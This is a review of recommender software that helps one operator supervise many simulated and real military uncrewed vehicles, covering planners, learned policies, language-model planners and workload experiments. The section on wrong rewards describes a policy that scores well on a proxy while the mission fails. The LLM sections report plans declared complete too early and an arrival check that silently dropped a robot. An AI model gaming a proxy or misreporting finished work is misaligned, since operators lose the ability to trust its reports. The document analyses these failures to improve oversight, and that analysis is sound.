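In the experiment with eight vehicles, one version of the software deliberately had a gap of this kind. It considered points, time and fuel but ignored the chance of detection. With that version, people scored lower when the graph showed only the software's top choice than when it showed four options. The experimenters had also expected this version to lead to more detections, but the results did not show this. The experimenters suggested that people watched more carefully for detection because the training had told them about the gap, a warning that operators on a real mission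 may not get.

Planning is harder when several events happen at once, even if the library covers each of them. Marsh and colleagues give a sequence of responses to a single damaging event: send two vehicles with cameras to investigate, send emergency vehicles, inspect closed roads for obstacles, then continue until the next message. These rules are straightforward for one event, but if three happen together, their plays may need the same two camera vehicles, and choosing the best plan for each event on its own may leave another without any response.

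Marsh and colleagues proposed treating five or more events awaiting attention as high complexity. They also suggested grouping messages and sensor reports that are close in time or place, to give the operator fewer parallel tasks. For example, a single aircraft might cover both a fence alarm and a nearby road. But closeness is an unreliable guide to whether events are related. Movement at the north fence and a fire at the harbour could be parts of one attack, and two alarms on the same stretch of fence could have separate causes. Marsh and colleagues outlined this method but did not test whether it reduced workload.

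When the library lacks a suitable play, an operator can create a new type of task, build a play from its parts or control a vehicle manually. All of these take more time than approving a proposal, and she is most likely to need them when something unfamiliar has happened. Developers can add the missing play afterwards, but they will never anticipate every event. Marsh and colleagues therefore began trying to make the software learn from the situations in which operators created tasks themselves.

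## How can a recommender learn what to suggest?

The most direct way to learn from operators is to record what they do and suggest it again. Marsh and colleagues began with this approach in IMPACT. Whenever an operator creates a task, their program saves the state of the simulation, including each vehicle's position, speed, remaining energy and current tasks. It then monitors the live simulation and generates the same task when the current state matches a saved one. If operators have usually sent an aircraft to the harbour when an unknown boat came near, the program should suggest sending one when the next boat does.

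This is a form of *k-nearest neighbours*, a method that finds the saved cases most similar to the present one. Similarity is hard to measure because the states of a dozen vehicles almost never match exactly. Marsh and colleagues converted the variables to a common scale so that units would not matter, but they had not decided whether every variable should count equally or how close a match had to be. The program also has no record of why the operator created a task. If she sent the aircraft because of the boat, the fuel level of a parked truck is irrelevant, but equal weighting would still count it. Marsh and colleagues thought neural networks might suit the problem better but would probably need far more examples. They described early efforts and gave no accuracy figures.

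### The Australian design of 2016

Saved cases help little in a situation that no operator has faced before. For such situations, Gossink and colleagues planned a recommender that combines learning from operators with three other sources of advice.

The recommender is a separate program, loosely coupled to the control system. The control system publishes a list of the recommendations it can accept and carry out. With IMPACT, the recommender could suggest a whole play, while a simpler station might accept only changes of course. The team started with its own small, fast simulation, which either a person or a program could control, and planned to replace it with IMPACT later.

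The recommender contains several agents that make suggestions, and an agent can have other agents below it. One might suggest searching the harbour, a second might choose the search pattern, and a third might suggest the next turn. A simple station could execute "turn left" but not "search the harbour", so the lower agents convert general suggestions into ones it can execute.

One component ranks and combines the agents' suggestions. Another, the *choice constrainer*, removes options that break a rule, such as a route across the runway. Combining the remaining suggestions is harder because the agents have no common scale. For example, one may give an action a value of 2.6, while another only indicates that an expert would probably do something else. Gossink and colleagues did not give a formula for resolving such disagreements.

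The table shows the four sources of advice.

| Source | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trying actions | Reinforcement learning, which favours actions that earned rewards | A simple simulation that the software can control |
| Watching experts | Supervised learning from recorded choices | Records of an expert at work, or of a program that imitates one |
| Reasoning ahead | A search through possible futures | A model of what each action leads to, and an efficient way to search it |
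| Rules from people | Rules of thumb and prohibitions | A language for writing the rules, and logic for applying them |

A recommender that reasons ahead needs no examples to learn from, but the number of possible futures grows very quickly. One aircraft with five possible actions at each step has nearly ten million possible sequences of ten steps. Two such aircraft together have about 95 trillion. The recommender therefore has to sample a small share of the futures or use rules to discard most of them.

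The sources can also provide examples for each other to learn from. Because experts are scarce, the Australian team planned to have the agents that learn by watching observe rule-based players and other learning agents as well as people. A rule-based player can complete thousands of missions overnight, but an agent that copies it will also copy its mistakes. The team's first working recommenders were rule-based and covered tasks such as searching in an expanding square around a point and following whatever the search found.

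### Learning to follow a boat

The team's first learning agent had to track a suspect boat. It was a *deep Q-network*, a type of neural network that DeepMind had used to play Atari games. The network took in six numbers: two for position, two for velocity and two for the sensor. It had two hidden layers and output an estimated value for each available action. In one version, the agent could move up, down, left or right at a constant speed. In another, it could turn left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The reward in both versions was minus the distance from the goal, so a shorter distance gave a higher reward.

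The estimated value Q(s, a) is the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. A *discount*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. After each action, the software compares its estimate with a target that includes the reward it has just received, *r*, and the best value available in the new state, *s′*:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

loss = ½ × (target − Q(s, a))²

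Gossink and colleagues also mention a different reward, which is positive for moving in the correct direction and negative for moving in the wrong one. Suppose an aircraft under this scheme flies away from the boat for one step to get around a no-fly zone and receives a reward of −1. If the discount is 0.9 and the best action in the new state has a value of 4, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. If the network's estimate was 2, the error is 0.6 and the loss is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18.

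Training then changes the network to reduce the loss. If the estimates were entries in a table and each update closed a tenth of the gap, this one would rise from 2 to 2.06. The step away from the boat earned a penalty, but its estimated value rose because it led to a better position. Repeated updates carry later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible. The value of 4 is itself an estimate and may be wrong, so a single update is weak evidence of the step's true value.

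The software stores its experiences and trains on random batches of them. It also has to try actions that look poor, or it would never discover that some are good. At first it chooses every action at random, then slowly reduces the share of random choices, for example to one in ten.

### Wrong rewards and new opponents

A network trained this way gives high values to whatever its designer rewarded, and closeness to the boat is only a rough measure of how useful the tracking is. Suppose an aircraft can stay 0.1 kilometres from the boat or follow it at 2 kilometres. If the reward at each step is minus the distance in kilometres and the discount is 0.9, the long-run values are −1 and −20, so the network will recommend the closer position. If the crew then hears the aircraft and throws the cargo overboard, the mission fails even though the software's score is high.

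The wide margin shows only that the close position is much better on distance, though the operator could easily mistake it for confidence. If the designer subtracts another 5 points for every step in which the crew can hear the aircraft, the value of the close position falls to −51 and the recommendation changes. As with the criteria in a planner's score, though, the designer has to think of including noise.

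Even with a good reward, a network can make poor recommendations when an opponent behaves differently from those in training. A network trained only on boats that hold their course may learn to recommend flying towards the point where the boat should be next, which is a bad choice if a smuggler turns behind a headland. The network will still produce a value for every action, but those values don't show that the situation is unfamiliar. In 2016 the Australian team was still working on simulated opponents that would try to avoid detection.

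The team planned to have its agents play against the evasive opponents. This should help, but only with tricks that the simulation allows. If a simulated boat cannot transfer its cargo to another boat, the tracking agent will never practise for that.

Learning by trial also takes a lot of practice. *GURU* (2026) describes a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) that directs a team of simulated aircraft. The test used 256 simulated worlds not used in training, and success meant that at least half the aircraft reached the objective area. The policy succeeded in about 1 per cent of the worlds after 10.5 million steps of practice, and in 48 per cent after 16.8 million. Separate rules determined which tactical options were legal, a job similar to the choice constrainer's. The calculation still only penalised aircraft for getting too close and did not forbid it, so a large enough gain elsewhere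 could outweigh the penalty.

### Mapping where a threat may be

By 2018 the Australian team had a recommender for a different task, identifying areas where a search is likely to detect a threat. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes how it uses intelligence reports and its own simulations of how threats behave. This gives the operator a reason to look in a particular place, and she or another program can then choose the vehicle.

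The tool combined three methods, including simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. *Simulated annealing* starts with one candidate, such as a search plan, and repeatedly makes small random changes. It accepts every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse plan so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one. In the standard form, it accepts a drop of *d* points in the score with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" *T* falls over time. A change that lowers the score by 2 points has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted when *T* is 4, but only about a 2 per cent chance when *T* is 0.5. *Evolutionary algorithms* keep many candidates at once, discard the worst, and combine and alter the rest.

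*Bayesian learning* revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a boat is in one of three places, with a probability of 0.5 for the north cove and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two. An aircraft searches the cove. In clear weather, its camera finds a boat that is there 80 per cent of the time and never reports one that isn't. This time it finds nothing. The overall probability of finding nothing was 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the probability that the boat is in the cove falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

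| Area | Before the search | Nothing found in clear weather | Nothing found in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| North cove | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Harbour mouth | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| South beach | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the case where fog cuts the camera's success rate to 20 per cent. The failed search is then only weak evidence against the cove, which is still the best place to look. If the software has no record of the fog, it will send the next aircraft to the harbour mouth.

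An operator can challenge this map more easily than a Q-value. If she knows that the cove is too shallow at low tide, she can lower its probability and see how the others change. The starting probabilities come partly from simulations of the opponent's behaviour, so the map depends on assumptions about the opponent. Failed searches will gradually raise the probability of places that the simulations underrated, but a place that starts at zero will stay at zero.

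### Plans from language models

Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. They can turn an order in ordinary language into a structured plan, a step that Marsh and colleagues left for later. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* reports that the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that translates plain language into tasks for several autonomous vehicles.

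The best measurements of how well this works come from simulations. In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,500 tasks involving fleets of 3 to 30 drones. The models could see only what was near each drone, and hidden checks determined whether each task was complete. With a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one model passed 30.6 per cent of the tasks. A framework that divided the work into stages, such as observing, planning and verifying, raised this to 57.9 per cent. The best combination of model and framework passed 70.3 per cent.

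The failures were concentrated in the work that matters most for an operator with many vehicles. These are the results for the best combination:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 146 | 98% |
| Delivery | 73 | 97% |
| Communication | 32 | 97% |
| Navigation | 339 | 75% |
| Search | 396 | 70% |
| Coordinating several drones | 514 | 54% |

Many of the failed plans were partly right. On average, the best combination met 85 per cent of the conditions in each task. A partly right plan could be worse for an operator than an obvious failure, because a plan that covers nine targets out of ten looks much like one that covers all ten.

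With the strongest model, the framework completed 211 tasks that the simple loop had failed, but failed 111 that the simple loop had completed. It also did worse on some checks of whether a target had been reached or an area fully searched. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions should avoid reporting that a task is complete too early.

The test was easier than a real mission in one respect, because the platform reported whether a task had passed and the software could try again. At a real harbour, nothing reports that a search has missed a boat. But the test was harder than using a recommender, because no operator reviewed the plans. An operator might catch some of the mistakes, so the failure rates apply only to the software working without one.

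### Adding a planner

A language model can write a fluent plan that no set of vehicles could carry out. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) concludes that explicit optimisation must still produce or verify the assignment of drones to tasks. It considers language models easiest to justify above the level of direct flight control, where they can interpret the mission and call other programs.

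Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PIP-LLM*, built a system like this for household and warehouse robots. The language model translates an order into a formal planning problem. A conventional planner works out what the team as a whole has to do, and a separate optimiser chooses the robots. The chosen robots must together have enough of each skill the job requires. Among the groups that qualify, the optimiser first minimises the longest trip and then the total distance.

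Suppose a load needs two units of carrying capacity. Robots A and B can each carry one unit and are 3 and 4 metres away. Robot C can carry two and is 6 metres away. The optimiser sends A and B because their longest trip is 4 metres, even though they travel 7 metres in total and C would travel only 6.

Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The *planning domain* is a prewritten description of the actions available to the team and their effects. The *debugger* and *verifier* check the formal problem and its solution, and send any errors back to the language model so it can try again.

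| Version | Tasks with several parts | Tasks needing robots with different abilities | Vague orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 87% | 68% |
| No debugger or verifier | 68% | 43% | 32% |
| No planning domain | 49% | 35% | 16% |

Even the full system failed on about a third of the vague orders. When the language model, rather than the optimiser, chose the robots, the success rates stayed the same but the longest trips became about a fifth longer. The optimiser therefore made the plans more efficient, while the planning domain and the checks made them more likely to work.

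The planning domain is also a serious limitation, because people have to write it and the system assumes that nothing changes unexpectedly. Events outside the domain cause the same difficulty as events outside IMPACT's library of plays. Success also fell to 80 and 70 per cent on two misspelt warehouse orders, each attempted ten times, because the model sometimes treated a misspelt product as a new one.

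Adding a formal scheduler to a language model does not always help much. In *FLEET* (2025), a language model with a scheduler succeeded in 59 per cent of tasks for two simulated robots, against 57 per cent for an earlier system that used only a language model. It did better when the robots had different abilities and slightly worse when tasks had to follow a particular order. A scheduler may have little to improve when there are only two robots.

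### Checking the plan against the order

Checking that a plan has the right form is much easier than checking that it does what the operator asked. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, examined both problems with a fleet of 20 simulated robots. They first tested plans without executing them, using 44 kinds of order. Five language models running on a local computer passed between 70.0 and 87.3 per cent of the time when their answers were not forced into a fixed format. Forcing the format helped some models but reduced one model's pass rate from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent.

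Some of these passes didn't show that the robots had followed the order. In one case, the check counted the destinations but didn't compare them with the coordinates in the order. In the simulation, an operator asked for a column of robots, but the model's plan put them side by side. The plan passed the format check, and the robots formed the wrong shape. Another time, the software reported that all the robots had arrived when one was still at its starting position, because a revised plan had dropped that robot and the arrival check no longer included it.

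Rules caught some mistakes. In three of 13 missions with a language model, the saved plan sent a second robot to collect a load that already had a carrier. Tuzov and colleagues added a rule that removes the extra robot when it can identify which one is going on to the destination. All 18 missions in their main series were successful, but two of them replaced runs that had failed before the rule was added. The series therefore doesn't measure the success rate or how much the rule helped.

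Checking whether a plan does what the operator wanted requires a second account of what that was. In *As You Wish* (2026), a paper on farm robots, one language model writes the mission and another independently turns the same order into logical conditions that the mission must satisfy. If the mission fails a condition, there may be a mistake in either one, but passing is weaker evidence that the mission is right, because both models are Anthropic's Claude and could misread an ambiguous order in the same way.

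*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) proposes checks that do not use a language model, including rules, probability estimates and conditions for calling in a person. A threat map could provide one of these checks. If the language model suggests searching the south beach and the map gives the beach a probability of 2 per cent, the software can ask the operator to review the suggestion.

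Checks can also stop a mission. *PEACE* (2026) places altitude and boundary limits outside the language model that plans a drone's flight. These limits block dangerous actions, but a blocked action can make the whole mission fail. In a busy control station, the operator will probably then have to find another plan.

### Comparing the approaches

| | Conventional planner | Learned policy | Language model |
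|---|---|---|---|
| Data needs | Plays, rules, weights and vehicle data that people supply | A realistic simulation and many practice runs, or many records of experts | A trained model, with descriptions of the vehicles and permitted actions |
| New situations | Has no suitable play, or recommends one that misses the point | May cope with similar cases, but still ranks actions in unfamiliar ones | Can usually produce a plan, which may be incomplete or impossible |
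| Recovering the reasons | The operator can trace the rules, scores and weights | The values show which action ranked highest, but not what made it rank there | The plan is readable, but the model's stated reasons may not be what produced it |

Language models are attractive because they need few examples from the particular base. They still require preparation, since the success rates of Shi and colleagues' system fell by about half or more without a planning domain. Much of the work moves from writing plays to describing what the vehicles can do and must never do.

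In a system that combines a language model with an optimiser, the operator can more easily find out why the optimiser chose an aircraft, based on distances and skills, than why the language model interpreted the order as it did. *PEACE* keeps a log of the planner's reasoning, the plan and the result of each step, so an investigator can find where a mission went wrong. An operator deciding whether to approve the plan has less time. It may be most useful to show her the software's interpretation of the order, such as "four robots side by side", next to the words she used.

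## Do recommendations lower workload in controlled experiments?

Operators usually receive recommendations together with other help, such as alerts, graphs or reasons, so if they find the job easier, any of these could be the cause. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the information that comes with it in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). They knew of no earlier experiment that had done so.

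The 142 participants, all students, chose between two simulated vehicles for each of 120 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, and the weights on these three criteria changed from mission to mission. Participants also had to allow for conditions such as traffic, but only those on a vehicle's path. They had a minute for each choice and learned immediately afterwards whether it was right.

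Each participant completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Three groups had different supporting information. The first had to work out the effect of traffic and other conditions from the map. The second saw a bar graph of the software's scores for each vehicle. The third saw the same graph with the adjustments behind each score. The software recommended the right vehicle in 82.5 per cent of missions, and the graphs also contained errors. Participants knew that the software was highly reliable but not perfect.

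Workload ratings did not differ significantly with and without a recommendation. People chose the right vehicle 89 per cent of the time with a recommendation, compared with 85 per cent without one, and took 16.1 seconds to make a correct choice instead of 17.4. Those who saw graphs also rated the system as slightly more usable with a recommendation (61.5 out of 100, compared with 58.5).

The amount of information did affect workload:

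| | No graph | Graph of scores | Graph of scores and adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct choice | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

The two groups with graphs also had to report after each mission whether the information had been accurate, which may account for some of their extra time and effort. The second and third groups are easier to compare because both had this duty. Of these two, the group that was shown more information was faster and rated its workload 6.4 points lower. Participants who could see each adjustment could spot a missing one without redoing the sum. Gegoff and colleagues also credit the simple symbols they used.

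The recommendation improved decisions and made them slightly faster, while the design of the supporting information changed how hard the work felt. It is less clear whether their effects depend on each other. The information significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, but a direct test found no significant difference between its benefit with and without one.

Workload may not have fallen because checking the recommendations took effort. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time. Participants did better than that, so they must have checked at least some recommendations. They also saved little time, about 80 seconds over 60 missions.

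### Advice about what to do next

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested software that advises an operator on which job to do next. The operator supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. Image-recognition software flagged possible finds, but it made enough mistakes that the operator had to confirm each one. The operator also had to deal with stuck drones, and could change their height and speed or the confidence level the image-recognition software needed to reach before sending an alert.

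The advising agent learned from recordings of people who had done the job without it. These recordings are expensive to collect, so Barr and colleagues replayed each one in the simulator with some of the operator's actions changed. They used the resulting 1,000 or so artificial missions to train a model to predict how well a mission would turn out. The main aim was to find people, but a mission's score could also reflect the area searched, how long alerts went unanswered, and whether there were more alerts than the operator could handle.

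During a mission, the agent regularly lists the available actions and predicts the result of each, taking into account how long the operator usually takes to perform that kind of action. It scores the predicted results and displays the three best actions, leaving out any with a negative score. For example, if false alarms are accumulating, it might suggest raising the confidence needed for an alert. The operator can ignore the suggestions.

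Each person in the test completed four 20-minute missions. Half had the agent only for the first two missions and half only for the last two, which stopped practice from favouring one condition. They rated their workload after each pair. Forty people took part in the research, but some only supplied recordings. Barr and colleagues do not give the size of the test group, but they mention ten unaided runs of one mission, which suggests about 20 people.

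With the agent, people found 20 per cent more targets, and the drones searched 26 per cent more of the area. The evidence is fairly strong for the extra area but weaker for the extra targets, which had a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test, a test that can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Average workload was 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without it, which is not a significant difference. Participants' actions help to explain this. Without the agent, they changed the search settings or an area's difficulty level an average of 2.25 times per mission. With it, they made an average of 6.75 changes, of which 4.25 followed the agent's advice and 2.5 were on their own initiative. The agent therefore gave them useful extra things to do without reducing what they already did. They also earned 15 cents for each target, so they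 had a reason to spend any spare time looking for more.

In an early version of the system, the agent's messages had their own tab, separate from the drones' alerts. Operators felt pressure to answer the alerts and often missed important advice. Barr and colleagues then put both kinds of message in one list and used colour to tell them apart.

### Work that the unaided operator misses

An unassisted operator's workload may be low only because she failed to notice a problem and so did no work on it. Comparing her workload with an assisted operator's would then be misleading.

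This probably affected NASA's 2024 test of an assistant. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four small simulated aircraft mapping a wildfire. In two of each pilot's four missions, the assistant showed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100 and recommended a play, such as returning to base, when the number reached 50. Without the assistant, the pilots could call the same plays, but they had to notice the problem and choose a response themselves.

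In one type of mission, a single aircraft's battery drained abnormally fast. Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots responded, and most of the others never noticed. In the other type, visibility fell for all four aircraft, and five pilots responded without the assistant. With it, all ten responded in both types of mission. When visibility fell, they took an average of 33.5 seconds to act, compared with 66.8 seconds for the five who responded without help. This difference understates the benefit because it leaves out the five who didn't respond without the assistant.

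Pilots rated their workload almost the same with the assistant (20.93 out of 100) as without it (22.37), although they handled more problems with it. Ratings this low left little room for a reduction. The missions meant to be harder received almost the same ratings as the easier ones, and Dulchinos and colleagues suspect that these missions were too easy to show a reduction. Some pilots said that monitoring weather and batteries by hand was more work, but the ratings barely reflect this.

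It is hard to tell how much the recommendation contributed, because the assistant also warned pilots that the risk was rising. A pilot who has missed a failing battery mainly needs to be told about it, since sending the aircraft home is then a fairly obvious response. A third condition with warnings but no recommendations would have shown whether the warning alone was enough.

IMPACT's developers tested its interface against a baseline version. Eight people each used 12 simulated vehicles to defend a base in four one-hour missions, completing a simpler and a more complex mission with each interface. They performed better with IMPACT's interface and preferred it. But the two versions differed in their whole design, so the result cannot show how much the vehicle recommendations helped compared with the plays or the displays. The preference also doesn't show that workload fell, because an operator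 may prefer an interface that lets her achieve more even if it is just as tiring.

### Guiding an automated planner

Researchers at MIT measured what a person adds to an automated planner and how busy that person is while guiding it. In their simulation, one operator supervised four vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and, with the operator's permission, attacked hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves through a kind of auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan. The operator could accept the resulting schedule, try to change it or add places to search.

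In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues varied how often the planner prompted the operator to review a new schedule. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine of the 31 participants followed the instruction to review schedules when prompted, and the main analysis covers those nine. They changed about a third of the schedules. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine participants with one person who accepted every schedule and never added a search on her own initiative.

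The nine operators found up to 50 per cent more targets than the obedient operator and searched up to 30 per cent more of the area. They were no better at destroying hostile targets and showed no detectable improvement in tracking. Human judgement helped in deciding where to look, but the software could follow a known target by itself.

The 50 per cent figure is probably optimistic for operators in general. The nine also performed better than the other 22 participants, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. The comparison combines two kinds of help, since the nine both changed schedules and added searches. It still shows that accepting every proposal can be a poor strategy even when it takes very little effort.

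On average, the nine operators were busy 44 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer. Busy time did not differ significantly between the three prompting rates. However, the operators searched less of the area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. Frequent interruptions may have taken up attention that the workload measure missed, because it did not count time spent watching the screen. Part of the drop may have occurred because the vehicles searched when they had no other task, and more frequent new schedules left them less time to do so.

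Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reasoned that operators might need fewer mental steps to judge a plan if the planner's priorities matched their own goals. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let some operators change those priorities during a mission. They split thirty people into three groups of ten. One group used a planner with fixed priorities. Another could choose one of five priorities at a time, such as covering the area or saving fuel. The third could choose any combination of the five.

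Clare and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in overall mission performance, busy time or how busy people said they were. However, people limited to one priority changed it an average of 28.3 times in a 20-minute mission, while those who could combine priorities made 12.4 changes. Three people, all in the group limited to one priority, destroyed a target when their orders forbade it. Setting the planner to pursue a single goal may have made it easier to forget the other instructions, although three cases are too few to be sure.

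The experimenters also timed replies to occasional messages, since a person with attention to spare should answer sooner. In a mission whose orders changed every five minutes, people who could combine priorities replied faster than people with the fixed planner at two of the four measurements. In the mission with constant orders, the experimenters found no difference. Because they ran several tests, one of the two positive results could be due to chance, though the first was strong (p = 0.001). If the difference is real, being able to adjust the planner freed some attention at particular moments, but measures covering the whole mission did not detect it.

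### Why workload can stay the same

In these experiments, performance improved more often than workload fell. One reason is that judging a recommender's proposals takes effort, which offsets some of the effort it saves. Results from the third group in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment suggest that making proposals easier to check could help.

Operators may also use the time they save to do the job more thoroughly. Those who used the advising agent made more adjustments and searched a larger area. This is a good use of time if the goal is to find missing people, but they cannot also spend that time supervising more drones. Participants thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it, but the experiment always used six, so it did not test those estimates.

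The rating scales add a further difficulty, because people fill them in afterwards and give one answer for a whole mission or session, which cannot show when the demand occurred. Suppose a 20-minute mission has a demand of 40 out of 100, except for two minutes at 90 when several alarms sound together. The average is 45. If a recommender cuts the demand in those two minutes to 60, the average falls only to 42. An experiment could easily miss that three-point change, even though the peak demand has fallen from near overload to a manageable level. People do not necessarily average in this way, however, and two frightening minutes may dominate their answer.

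NASA-TLX also measures how demanding the work was, not how long it took. An operator who finishes a set of missions sooner at the same intensity may reasonably give the same rating. For staffing decisions, researchers would also need to record the time spent.

A recommender might reduce workload more in conditions these experiments did not test. Gegoff and colleagues' participants dealt with one mission at a time, so they never had to keep one event waiting while judging a proposal for another. The NASA pilots had very little to do for most of each mission. All the vehicles were simulated, and an operator responsible for real ones may check proposals more carefully.

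### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant difference means the data do not rule out a true difference of zero, but they may not rule out a large difference either, particularly when few people took part.

The NASA ratings show how wide the uncertainty can be. Workload was 1.44 points lower with the assistant. The published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, are 2.33 and 2.55. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

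√(2.33² + 2.55²) ≈ 3.45

With ten pilots, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.26 standard errors, or 7.8 points, either side of the estimate. By this rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 9 points to an increase of about 6. A 9-point reduction from 22 would be substantial. The same pilots gave both sets of ratings, so the proper interval is probably narrower, but calculating it would require each pilot's scores.

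To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter. If they chose 5 points, the whole interval would have to lie within 5 points of zero, and the NASA interval does not. Barr and colleagues treat their similar averages as support for the hypothesis that the agent leaves mental demand largely unchanged. The hypothesis may be true, but they do not report how much the ratings varied, so readers cannot tell how large a difference they could have missed.

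Gegoff and colleagues provide the best evidence against a large reduction in workload, because their 142 participants rated workload both with and without recommendations. The result applies most directly to novices choosing between two vehicles with help from software that is right about four times in five. A more reliable recommender might need less checking and reduce workload more.

The table summarises the experiments. All of them used simulated vehicles, and "no difference" means that the researchers found no statistically significant one.

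| Experiment | Design and sample | Comparison | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 142 students; everyone tried both conditions | Recommendation or none | 89% correct against 85%; slightly faster | No difference |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Same students, in three groups | Amount of supporting information | No overall difference in accuracy | Lower with scores and adjustments than with scores alone |
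| Barr and colleagues | Probably about 20 people; everyone tried both conditions | Advising agent or none | 20% more targets; 26% more area | No difference |
| Dulchinos and colleagues | 10 pilots; everyone tried both conditions | Assistant with warnings and recommendations, or none | All 10 responded to each problem, against 2 and 5 | No difference |
| IMPACT evaluation | 8 people; everyone tried both conditions | IMPACT or baseline interface | Better with IMPACT | People preferred IMPACT, which is not a workload measure |
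| Cummings and colleagues | 9 of 31 people analysed, plus one obedient operator | Guiding the planner or accepting every schedule | Up to 50% more targets | Busy 44% of the time; no difference between prompting rates |
| Clare and colleagues | 30 people in three groups | Adjustable or fixed priorities | No overall difference | No overall difference; faster replies at two moments |

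## What have military trials shown?

In November 2018, one operator used Allied IMPACT, the five-nation version of the IMPACT control station, to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Six were real and included aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The other 11 were simulated.

The trials were part of a larger event at HMAS Creswell, an Australian naval base on Jervis Bay. SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019) describes the event as combining an industry exhibition, multinational scientific trials, and exercises with equipment that the Australian navy and army already used. Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, took part in the scientific trials. Its *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems military* gives their aim as commanding a mixed fleet, including underwater vehicles, in missions such as mine countermeasures.

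### The station and its logging tool

Pongracic and colleagues count 22 components in Allied IMPACT, from 14 organisations across the five countries. They include the recommender that maps where a search is likely to find a threat, and a program that gives spoken briefings and can explain a recommendation on request. More than 100 scientists from eight laboratories worked on the demonstration, which followed preparatory events that began in 2016.

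The Australian laboratory's review and logging tool, DARRT, calculated and stored performance measures during each mission and displayed every vehicle's current status and mode. After each mission it produced a multimedia review, so the team could discuss what happened while people still remembered it.

A log like this can show how long each step of a response takes. Suppose it shows that an operator opened an intruder alert after 70 seconds and approved a play 30 seconds later. A recommender that halved her decision time would save 15 seconds, but a better alert that halved the delay before she opened it would save 35. Pongracic and colleagues report that the tool worked well for rapid reviews, but they do not publish such a breakdown.

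### Live and simulated trials

Seven military experts from Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada evaluated the station in two sets of trials.

| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| Person at the controls | Someone with experience of Allied IMPACT | The military experts |
| Experts' role | Watching, commenting and rating | Operating the station |
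| Mission | Three scenarios: smuggling, protecting a military unit and an attack on a base | One hour with elements of all three scenarios, four types of event and 35 tasks |

These are the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mission completeness | Over 92% on average |
| Response time to intruders | 100.5 seconds, with a spread of 28.3 |
| Response time to the commander's questions | 69 seconds, with a spread of 45 |
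| Accuracy of answers to the commander | Over 95% |
| Workload from time pressure and mental effort | Acceptable, with some shedding of lower-value tasks |
| Situation awareness | High overall |
| Trust and teamwork with the software | Varied somewhat |

Pongracic and colleagues do not say which trials each figure comes from. They planned to collect performance data with the experts at the controls, so the times and percentages probably come from the simulated trials. If so, the results do not show that one person ran six real vehicles and 11 simulated ones and completed 92 per cent of the mission, because the vehicle count and the completion rate may describe different people doing different missions.

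The spread of the response times is probably a standard deviation. For the commander's questions it is large compared with the average, so some answers must have taken much longer than 69 seconds. That may not matter for a routine question about fuel, but a delay could matter with an intruder, because a boat travelling at 30 knots covers about a mile in 100 seconds. The intruder figure is harder to judge without knowing whether timing stopped when the operator gave an order or when a vehicle arrived.

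### What the Allied IMPACT results support

The trials show that software and vehicles from several countries could work together under one operator, and that people could complete most of a demanding mission with the station. They do not show that the station improved performance or reduced workload, because nobody did the same missions with a different station or a conventional crew. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the average of 92 per cent is better or worse than a conventional crew would achieve.

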